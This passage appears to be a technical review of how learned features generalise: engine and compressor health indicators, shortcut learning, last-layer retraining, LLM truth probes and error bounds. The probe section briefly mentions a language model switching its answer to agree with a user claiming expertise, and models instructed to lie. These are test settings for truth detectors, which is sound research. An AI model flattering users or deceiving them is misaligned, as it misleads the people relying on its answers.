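| Clock, lifespans varying by 40% | 1.00 | 0.670 | 1.00 |

The two turbofan indicators combine signals from 218 simulated engines in the 2008 prediction competition. Choosing one by eye took several weeks of expert analysis. For the other, Coble and Hines used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to maximise the sum of the three scores. The resulting indicator scored 2.65 out of 3. A feature that only counted elapsed cycles would score higher whenever the standard deviation of lifespans was less than about 44% of their mean. The search avoided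 selecting such a feature only because the cycle count was not among its candidates.

Even there, an indicator with a high score could predict poorly. The indicator chosen by eye had a total score of 2.57, but predictions based on it had a mean absolute percentage error of nearly 100% on the test cases. Most of these predictions were accurate to within a few percent, but several huge errors accounted for most of the average. Predictions from the algorithm's indicator were better.

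Monotonicity has the most obvious gap as a test of whether an indicator will transfer to new units. It depends only on the direction of change, so an indicator can score 1 in every run even if it bears no relation to the point of failure. Trendability ignores speed. If two units' indicators both rise in straight lines, the score is 1 even when one rises three times as fast as the other.

Prognosability is the only one of the three scores that can be low for a clock, and only if the scored units have different lifespans. If the training units happen to live equally long, a clock will score close to 1. The score also doesn't show whether units in a new population will fail at a different value. None of the three formulas compares units at the same age, which would show whether an indicator contains anything beyond elapsed time.

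### Choosing a signal for aircraft compressors

In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) tried to stop a model from using flight time as a shortcut. They found that their own way of representing time caused much of the error on new units. They had 18 complete service records of compressors that supply air for an aircraft's cabin and anti-icing systems. Collins Aerospace, where Prakash works, supplied the data and funded the research. The records ended with planned removals, so the lifespans may reflect maintenance decisions as well as wear.

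To choose a signal, they standardised every sensor channel within each record, scored it on three measures, and averaged each score over all the records. The channel's share in the main patterns of variation, found by principal component analysis, and its monotonicity each had a weight of one quarter. Its absolute Spearman correlation with cumulative flight hours had a weight of one half. They call this correlation trendability, although Coble and Hines define that term differently.

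Half of the total therefore measures how closely a signal tracks elapsed time. Taking the absolute value of each correlation before averaging adds to the problem, because the correlations of a signal that drifts up in one compressor and down in another no longer cancel.

Surge margin scored highest, mainly because it correlates strongly with flight hours. It is the distance between a compressor's operating point and the point at which the airflow becomes unstable. Eroded blades, dirt and wider gaps all reduce it, so there is a good physical reason to use it, which makes the choice more credible than the score alone would.

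Surge margin also changes with speed, and these changes are about as large as the whole decline due to wear. Zhang and colleagues kept only the readings from high-speed flight, mostly climb and cruise, and averaged them over sliding windows of flight hours. Let M be the average in a window, M₀ the value in the compressor's first window, and t the flight hours so far. They computed two features:

f_A = M / t and f_B = (M₀ − M) / t.

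f_A is described as the current health level relative to accumulated use, and f_B as the average rate of decline. Dividing by t makes both features depend on age. If surge margin falls by a quarter between hour 1,000 and hour 7,000, f_A shrinks by a factor of 9.3, of which a factor of 7 comes from the hours alone. The two features also add up to M₀/t, so a model that has both can recover flight time if the compressors start with similar surge margins.

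### A periodic code for flight time

The model's target was the fraction of life remaining, 1 − t/T. Zhang and colleagues did not want to supply t directly because a model could then combine it with a typical training lifespan and ignore wear. They used a positional encoding instead, a method that transformer networks use to represent the order of words. It replaces t with four numbers:

sin(2πt/T₁), cos(2πt/T₁), sin(2πt/T₂) and cos(2πt/T₂).

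The sine and cosine for T₁ represent elapsed time t as a position on a circle, which repeats every T₁ hours. This removes the straight-line relation with remaining life, but within one turn each position still corresponds to exactly one value of t, so a flexible model can still work out the elapsed time.

In the main experiment, they trained on only two compressors, both from the left side of one aircraft, with lifespans of about 6,900 and 6,300 hours. They then tested on three others. The table gives mean absolute errors in flight hours for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees:

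| Inputs | Same aircraft, new position (life 9,665 h) | New aircraft, familiar position (6,600 h) | New aircraft and position (11,300 h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_A only | 1,530 | 585 | 1,770 |
| f_B only | 1,892 | 926 | 1,931 |
| f_A and f_B, no encoding | 1,342 | 435 | 1,730 |
| Fixed encoding only | 1,558 | 593 | 1,150 |
| f_A, f_B and fixed encoding | 1,530 | 128 | 1,952 |
| f_A, f_B and adaptive encoding | 1,222 | 245 | 1,149 |

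Adding the fixed encoding to f_A and f_B cut the error from 435 to 128 hours on the compressor that lasted 6,600 hours. On the compressor that lasted 11,300 hours, about 70% longer than the training units, it raised the error from 1,730 to 1,952 hours.

Zhang and colleagues explain that late in a long-lived unit's life, the encoding takes values that were not in the training data. The encoding can also repeat earlier values. If T₁ is 6,600 hours, a second cycle starts at that point, and a compressor at 7,900 hours has the same time features as one at 1,300.

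For comparison, suppose a plain clock predicts the fraction of life remaining from elapsed hours, t, alone. The training lifespans average 6,600 hours, so it predicts 1 − t/6,600 until that point and zero afterward. For units that last longer and have evenly spaced readings, its mean error is half the difference between their lifespan and 6,600 hours, if we convert fractions to hours as the study does. That is almost no error for the compressor that lasted 6,600 hours, about 1,530 hours for the one that lasted 9,665, and 2,350 for the one that lasted 11,300.

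The 128-hour error is therefore weak evidence that the model measured wear, because that compressor happened to last as long as the average training unit. On the compressor from the same aircraft, the model with the fixed encoding had the same error as the clock. On the longest-lived compressor, the model's error of 1,952 hours was lower than the clock's 2,350, but surge margin didn't cause the improvement. The fixed encoding alone had an error of 1,150 hours, and adding f_A and f_B raised it to 1,952.

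### Estimating the lifespan from the early trend

The repair gives each compressor its own dial, scaled to an estimate of its lifespan:

1. Fit a straight line, M = α + βt, to the compressor's early surge margins.
2. In the training compressors, calculate the average ratio of final to initial surge margin. Multiply it by the new compressor's M₀ to get a failure threshold, M_fail.
3. Find the time at which the line reaches the threshold: T̂ = (M_fail − α)/β.
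4. Set T₁ = T̂ and T₂ = T̂/4. Encode the training compressors in the same way, each with its own estimated lifespan.

In a hypothetical example, surge margin starts at 20 and the threshold is 14. If the margin falls by 1 every 1,000 hours, the estimated lifespan is 6,000 hours. If it falls half as fast, the estimate is 12,000 hours. The method needs no failure data from the new compressor, but when the margin falls slowly, a small error in the rate can change the estimate a lot.

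With the adaptive encoding, the error on the longest-lived compressor fell from 1,952 hours to 1,149. A Gaussian process, a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, had an error of 761 hours. On the compressor whose lifespan matched the training units, gradient boosting's error rose from 128 hours to 245, because the encoding used an imperfect estimate in place of a period that already fitted.

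The fixed encoding alone, with no surge-margin data, had a mean error of 1,150 hours on the longest-lived compressor, almost the same as the full adaptive model's 1,149. The full model had a higher R² (0.792 compared with 0.577), so its squared error was about half as large and it made fewer very large errors. With two training compressors and one test compressor, it is hard to know whether the similar mean errors are a coincidence.

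An accurate lifespan estimate T̂ nearly determines the fraction of life remaining, which is then close to 1 − t/T̂. This formula would be a natural baseline. For the compressor from the same aircraft, the early trend overestimated the lifespan by 21%. With that estimate, the formula would have a mean error of about 840 hours over an evenly sampled life, compared with 1,222 hours for the full model. The learned model may therefore have added error to a simple extrapolation, at least on that compressor.

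The errors in hours also look smaller than an operator could expect. Zhang and colleagues converted each predicted fraction of life remaining to hours by multiplying it by the compressor's true lifespan, which nobody knows before the end. An operator with only the flight hours t and the predicted fraction f could calculate the remaining hours as t × f/(1 − f). Suppose a compressor has flown 2,000 of its eventual 10,000 hours and the model predicts 0.85 instead of 0.80. The error is 500 hours under the study's conversion. The operator would calculate 11,333 hours remaining instead of 8,000, an error of 3,333.

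### Eighteen held-out compressors

A broader test held out each of the 18 compressors in turn and trained on the other 17. The fixed encoding used the average lifespan of the training compressors as its period. For gradient boosting, the adaptive encoding lowered the mean error from 1,276 hours to 426, and the median from 967 to 157. The Gaussian process with adaptive encoding had a mean error of 412 hours.

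This is much stronger evidence than the main experiment. The study's text reports 15 improved cases, but its results table shows 16. With gradient boosting, the error rose only for Unit 02, from 734 to 1,049 hours, and Unit 09, from 716 to 1,225 hours. Zhang and colleagues group Unit 11 with these failures, although its error fell from 2,141 to 1,303 hours. Unit 07's error also remained large, falling from 2,955 to 1,152 hours.

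Units 02, 09 and 11 had weak early trends. Their early-life monotonicity averaged 0.013, compared with 0.081 for the other fifteen units. Even at 0.081, only about 54% of the steps went in the more common direction. At 0.013, rises and falls are almost equally common, so the fitted slope depends heavily on noise and the estimated lifespan can be far off.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using low monotonicity in the first 20% of observations as a warning that the lifespan estimate is unreliable. An operator can't tell when the first 20% of a compressor's life is over, so a practical rule would need to use a fixed number of flight hours. The rule is also based on the same 18 compressors where the pattern appeared, so it would need testing on others.

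The comparison between encodings shows that rescaling time helps, but not how much the wear features add once the model has a good estimate of lifespan. Measuring that would require adding 1 − t/T̂ and a model with only the adaptive encoding to the 18-compressor test. Both would estimate lifespan from surge margin without using its later values.

The repair also depends on surge margin declining in a roughly straight line. In *Analytical Health Indices*, Dersin, Goglio and colleagues modelled health at time t as 1 − bt^p, which falls from 1 at the start of life to 0 at failure. The exponent p is 1 for a straight line and larger if most of the decline comes late. They estimated 0.94 for a set of batteries and 3.35 for simulated turbofan engines. Suppose we draw a line through the health values at the start of life and one-fifth of the way to failure, then extend it to zero health. The estimated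 lifespan would be about 9% too short for the batteries and about 44 times the actual lifespan for the engines.

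## Features learned by neural networks

Engineers designed nearly all the features discussed so far, so they knew what each one measured. A neural network computes its own features. It passes raw data through a series of layers, each of which turns its inputs into new numbers. The last layer usually makes the prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average error on the training examples. That average does not depend on whether a feature will have the same relation to the outcome in other data. A network can therefore rely on an unstable feature because the feature predicts well in training or is easy to learn.

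### A stable feature and a more accurate one

Suppose the outcome y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two features measure it with independent noise:

x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = y + e₂,

where e₁ has a variance of 1 and e₂ a variance of 0.25. Least squares finds the weights in ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by solving

2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 1,

which gives w₁ = 1/6 and w₂ = 4/6. x₂ gets four times the weight because its noise has a quarter of the variance. The expected squared error is 1/6, or about 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the best model that uses only x₁.

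Now suppose x₂ reverses sign in a new population, so that x₂ = −y + e₂. For a given y, the average prediction becomes y/6 − 4y/6 = −y/2, and the expected squared error is

(−1/2 − 1)² + (1/6)² × 1 + (4/6)² × 0.25 = 2.39.

A milder change, in which x₂ keeps its variance but loses all relation to y, is also enough to make the model worse than guessing:

| Model | Error in the training population | Error if x₂ becomes uninformative | Error if x₂ reverses sign |
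|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x₁ only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |

A few counterexamples in the training data would not help much. If x₂ has the reversed sign in 5% of the training examples, the best weights are 0.26 for x₁ and 0.53 for x₂. The error is then 0.18 for the ordinary examples and 1.76 for the reversed ones. The average error, 0.26, is still well below the 0.5 for a model that uses only x₁.

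If half the examples have the reversed sign, the weight on x₂ falls to zero and the weight on x₁ rises to 0.5. Both features were available all along, and only the weights had to change. (Invariance-based training, which a later section covers, tries to find such weights by comparing several populations.)

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It learned position, and its accuracy fell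 to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the network could guess reasonably well from the hospital alone. The bearing networks in an earlier section failed in much the same way, by recognising the bearing instead of the fault.

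### Simple features

The unstable feature in the two-feature example was the better predictor, but networks can also rely on a feature that predicts less well if it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. The simplest feature in the paper needs a single threshold, with one class above it and the other below. In the more complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, which take four or six thresholds to separate.

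Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples and testing the network again. In one set of experiments, every feature alone could predict the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together made no difference, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

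When noise limited the simple feature to predicting 95% of the labels, the networks still ignored the seven-band features, which could have predicted every label, and scored about 95% on test data. In this case the bias towards simple features lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in more realistic data. Networks that classified images by texture learned from a few low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes across an image, even though the many high-frequency components, which describe fine detail, were more predictive.

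### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the preference for simple features depends on how much data a network has. They compare training with compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. If describing a rule takes L bits, and correcting its predictions takes D extra bits per example, the total for N examples is

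L + N × D.

L is smaller for simpler rules, and D is smaller for more accurate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.3, and a stable feature has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. The stable feature has the lower total, L + ND, once N exceeds 900/0.2, or 4,500 examples. A third rule that also identifies which source each example came from, with L = 10,000 and D = 0, has the lowest total once N exceeds 9,000/0.1, or 90,000 examples. On this account, a network would use the stable feature only when trained on between 4,500 and 90,000 examples.

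Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to sort images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The digit's shape was the stable feature, its colour was a simple shortcut, and a small watermark was a complex cue that differed between sources. They varied how noisy the features were and how many watermark patterns a network would have to learn. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across these settings, although the networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

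The agreement is a little less surprising than it looks, because they estimated L from how quickly a network learned each feature by itself. But they still had to predict which feature the network would use when both were present. The theory also doesn't obviously explain the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had enough data to learn the complex features but didn't use them.

If Marty and colleagues are right, collecting more data from the same sources can eventually make a model less reliable on new sources. The bearing networks may be an example, since they were trained on many signals from very few bearings.

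### Why a perfect stable feature may not be enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why models use an unstable feature even when the stable one is simple and predicts every label. They found two causes in linear classifiers.

They call one of them geometric skew. A linear classifier adds up weighted features to get a score and predicts a class from its sign. Among the classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights is the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, tends towards this classifier in linear models if it runs long enough.

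Suppose the stable feature is always on the correct side of zero. The background is a second feature of size 1 that matches the label in most examples and contradicts it in a few. A large group usually contains harder examples than a small one, so let the smallest value of the stable feature be 0.5 in the matching group and 2 in the other. The weights w and u on the stable feature and the background must then satisfy

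0.5w + u ≥ 1 and 2w − u ≥ 1.

With the stable feature alone, w would have to be 2, and the sum of squares would be 4. The weights w = 0.8 and u = 0.6 also satisfy both conditions, with a sum of squares of 1, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the background. If the background of the hardest matching example changes, the example's score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong.

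Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on two image datasets that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, as this argument requires. They also proved bounds on u for a class of simple tasks. Let r be the size of the weight vector needed to classify the contradicting examples with the stable features alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ u ≤ 1/r − 1.

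If r is 0.01, u must be at least 0.8. If r is 0.9, u can be at most 0.11.

Statistical skew, the other cause, comes from stopping training after a finite time. In a simple example, the stable feature always equals the label, which is 1 or −1, while the unstable feature equals the label in 90% of examples and its opposite in the other 10%. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the unstable feature. But gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, where all examples have the same influence, so its first step raises the stable weight by 1 unit and the unstable weight by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. As training continues, the examples that the classifier already gets right have less and less influence, so it becomes slower to correct its reliance on the unstable feature.

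For the exponential loss, a close relative of the loss that most classifiers use, we can solve this case exactly. After training for time t with very small steps, the ratio of the unstable weight to the stable one is

[ln(1 + 1.8t) − ln(1 + 0.2t)] / [ln(1 + 1.8t) + ln(1 + 0.2t)].

It starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.26 at t = 100, but takes a hundred times as much training to halve from there, reaching 0.13 at t = 10,000.

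To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added an unstable feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates do not change which examples are hardest, so they cannot cause geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the unstable feature than networks trained on equal copies. Cutting long runs into many similar windows could have the same effect in a lifetime model, by giving the longest-lived units more influence early in training.

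### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A network trained twice on the same data often fails in different ways each time, although the causes above suggest that it should fail in the same way. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal y exactly in the training population. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly, so every such pair has zero error on held-out data from that population. If x₂ later reverses sign, the squared error is 4w₂² on average, where w₂ is the weight on x₂. This is 0 for a model that used only x₁, 1 for one that weighted them equally and 4 for one that used only x₂.

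D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure could return many models with similar held-out error. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested the copies on ordinary images, on corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings:

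| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of which networks would do well on corrupted ones. A much larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy also varied more on corrupted images. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

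D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten networks that detected a diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between networks on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. Having only 287 of these images would itself increase the variation, but a test that allowed for sample size gave a p-value of 0.007.

Training several copies of a network with different seeds is an easy way to look for features that fail on held-out runs, if data from a new source are available to compare the copies on. Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

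### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on an unstable feature may still compute the stable one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images have a mismatched background. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

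A network trained on data with 5% mismatches had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and one trained without mismatches had 38.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the two networks scored 93.7% and 94.0%. A network trained on balanced data did only slightly better, with 94.7%. The first two had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when there was one.

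The remedy changes only those final weights:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Collect a small set of new examples with equal numbers of each combination of label and unstable feature.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set.

On four standard benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues got these results:

| Benchmark | Unstable feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
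|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages use the training mix of groups, in which the unstable feature helps prediction, so a model that relies on it less should lose some average accuracy.

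The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on a large collection of photographs and may have learned the bird features there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks trained from scratch on images like those Shah and colleagues had used, which place a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, a new last layer could predict the label from the complex picture almost as well as a network trained on the complex pictures alone.

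Shah and colleagues had studied the case where the digit always matched. In that case, the new layer still worked well if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Simplicity bias therefore seems to affect the final weights more often than the features, except when the simple feature predicts perfectly in training and is much easier to learn.

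Retraining only the last layer can also be much less effective than retraining the whole network. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Fitting a new last layer to images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) later tested last-layer retraining on medical data. It found that retraining could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to unstable features.

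In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that most of the benefit of retraining the last layer came from using better-balanced examples. They were trying to explain other researchers' reports that retraining helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, in both the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave a significant gain only if its examples were better balanced than the training set.

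We would expect this from the two-feature example, because refitting the weights to another sample with 5% reversals would give 0.26 and 0.53 again. To use the method, one must therefore know which feature is unstable and have examples in which that feature does not match the outcome. If every fast-charged cell in a battery dataset failed early, no subset of the dataset would contain such examples.

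### Probes for true statements

Researchers use a technique similar to last-layer retraining to study what large language models represent. They run statements through a model, record the activations (the numbers that one of its layers computes), and train a linear probe to predict something about each statement, such as whether it is true. Only the probe's weights change during training, while the model stays fixed. The probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, b is a constant, and w is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of activations.

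If a model represented truth along a single direction, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on the 32-layer model Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish true statements from false ones. The training statements were simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the relation reversed for the probes from layers 4 to 10. Their AUROC was about 0, meaning they gave nearly every false statement a higher score than the true ones.

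A probe would behave this way if it had learned whether the city and the country match. A match makes a statement true without negation and false with it, so training data without negation could not separate matching from truth. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, with one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. The shares were equal by layer 12. In the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Scores on statements without negation were excellent at every layer, so they could not be used to tell which layers' probes would work on negated ones.

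### Transfer between kinds of truth

Probes also differ in how far they transfer between subjects. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but probes transferred poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh gave substantially worse results than training on the seventh, and the best combination of the six existing directions still performed worse.

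Azizian and colleagues describe the directions as nearly orthogonal because most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. That description seems too strong. They studied a space of 3,584 dimensions, where random directions would typically have cosine similarities within about 0.03 of zero, so a similarity of 0.4 would indicate considerable shared structure.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred much better between five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. They chose the layer by its performance across these same kinds, which may have slightly inflated the result. But the probes did little better than chance in two other settings, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.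 In the other, researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. Probes trained and tested within any single setting scored above 0.95.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the settings together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on one setting often miss it. Their test is easier than leaving a dataset out, because every setting contributed training examples, so their result is compatible with that of Azizian and colleagues. A direction that works everywhere may exist, but data from only some tasks may underspecify it, because many other directions work equally well on those tasks.

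Ying and colleagues used a modified cosine similarity between two probes to account for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets. This measure gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The modified version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes comes from the test dataset and is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate closely with it must also do well. Calculating the measure requires labels from the new dataset, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one.

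### Removing cues from the labels

Another way to improve transfer is to make shortcuts useless during training. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes that detect correct answers partly rely on cues such as an answer's length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so no property of the question and answer alone could predict the label.

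They trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on two other question sets without retraining. The table gives the AUROC for probes trained with ordinary labels and with balanced ones:

| Language model | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
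| Gemma 2 2B | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the balanced probes on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as we would expect if they had used cues specific to TriviaQA. But balancing wasn't the only difference, because the balanced probes read the activations at the added word and the ordinary ones read them at the end of the answer. Asking whether "True" is right may itself make the model's assessment easier to read.

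Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of Gemma's activations a probe needs by retraining it on only the directions that accounted for most of the activations' variation on TriviaQA. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA, but its result on PopQA was no longer statistically significant. Simplifying the probe using TriviaQA alone would have discarded much of what it needed for PopQA.

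Training on more varied data seems to help probes, as it helped Paulson and colleagues' battery models. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on definitions of words from many subjects transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities.

A probe sometimes does better on a dataset when it is trained on a different one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may give a clearer signal of truth than exam questions, which a model often cannot answer.

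## What generalisation theory guarantees

The experiments so far tested particular models on particular new data. Researchers in learning theory try to prove an upper limit, or bound, on the error of every model of a given kind. Each bound depends on an assumption about how the new data relate to the training data. The simplest assumption is that both come from the same population.

### Each run counts once

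*Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* applies this assumption to lifetime models. Suppose engineers train on n complete runs, picked independently from one population, and all labels and predictions lie between 0 and B. (Engineers often cap remaining life to achieve this, for example at 125 cycles for the C-MAPSS engines.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error on new runs then differs from the error on the training runs by at most

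B² √[(2p ln(2en/p) + 2 ln(4/δ)) / n],

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The pseudo-dimension p measures how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can set a level at each input so that the models' predictions fall above and below the levels in every possible combination. For a linear model, p equals the number of coefficients. The limit holds for all models in the class at once, so it also covers the one that fits the training runs best by luck.

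The proof takes three steps:

1. Average a model's squared error over each run. This gives one number per run, between 0 and B². Neighbouring windows resemble each other, but that no longer matters because they all contribute to the same number.
2. The runs are independent, so these n numbers are independent draws from one distribution.
3. Apply a standard theorem that limits how far the average of n such numbers can lie from its expected value, for every model in the class.

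The sample size is therefore the number of runs, just as the effective sample size is the number of units when windows from the same unit are perfectly correlated. The proof uses the pseudo-dimension of the models, but the standard theorem requires that of the averaged errors, which can be larger, so the true limit may be higher than the formula gives.

Even as it stands, the formula guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. For a network with p = 320 trained on 100 runs, with δ = 0.05, the limit is about 1.87B². The squared error can never exceed B², so this limit guarantees nothing. For a model with two parameters, the limit is about 0.56B². If such a model fitted the training runs perfectly and B were 125 cycles, its RMSE on new runs could still be as high as 93 cycles.

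Predicting B/2 for every run, regardless of the data, gives an error of at most 62.5 cycles, or a squared error of at most 0.25B². The two-parameter model would need about 620 runs for its limit to fall below 0.25B², and the network would need about 73,000.

### A calibrated constant

To get usable numbers, the paper's two authors replaced the bound with a formula that has an adjustable constant:

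RMSE = α₀B √(p/n).

They chose α₀ = 0.126 so that an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, would have a predicted RMSE of 20 cycles after training on 200 engines from FD001, although such a network had reached 16.2 cycles with 100 engines. They kept the constant fixed for other networks and machines.

The values of p are also uncertain. The LSTM's value of 320 is described as roughly its number of weights times its number of layers, but 5,120 weights and two layers give 10,240.

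Applying the formula to the four networks they list for FD001, each trained on 100 engines, gives:

| Network | p | RMSE from the formula | Observed RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 48 | 10.9 | 23.8 |
| LSTM | 320 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| Convolutional network | 480 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Transformer | 640 | 39.8 | 14.7 |

The simple network's error is more than twice the formula's supposed upper limit. The formula covers only the error that comes from having too few runs, and this network may have been too simple to predict well however many runs it had. The formula also ranks the networks in almost the reverse of the observed order.

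For the other machines, the formula's values are too high to provide a strong test of it. For a convolutional network trained on 124 battery cells, it gives 572 cycles, but always predicting the average training life has an RMSE of about 400 cycles on Severson and colleagues' primary test set. For a small network trained on six bearings, it gives 14,663 seconds with B = 25,000, but always predicting B/2 is never off by more than 12,500 seconds, and published errors were about 3,000 seconds. Many other formulas would also have exceeded the observed errors, so the comparison is weak support for this one.

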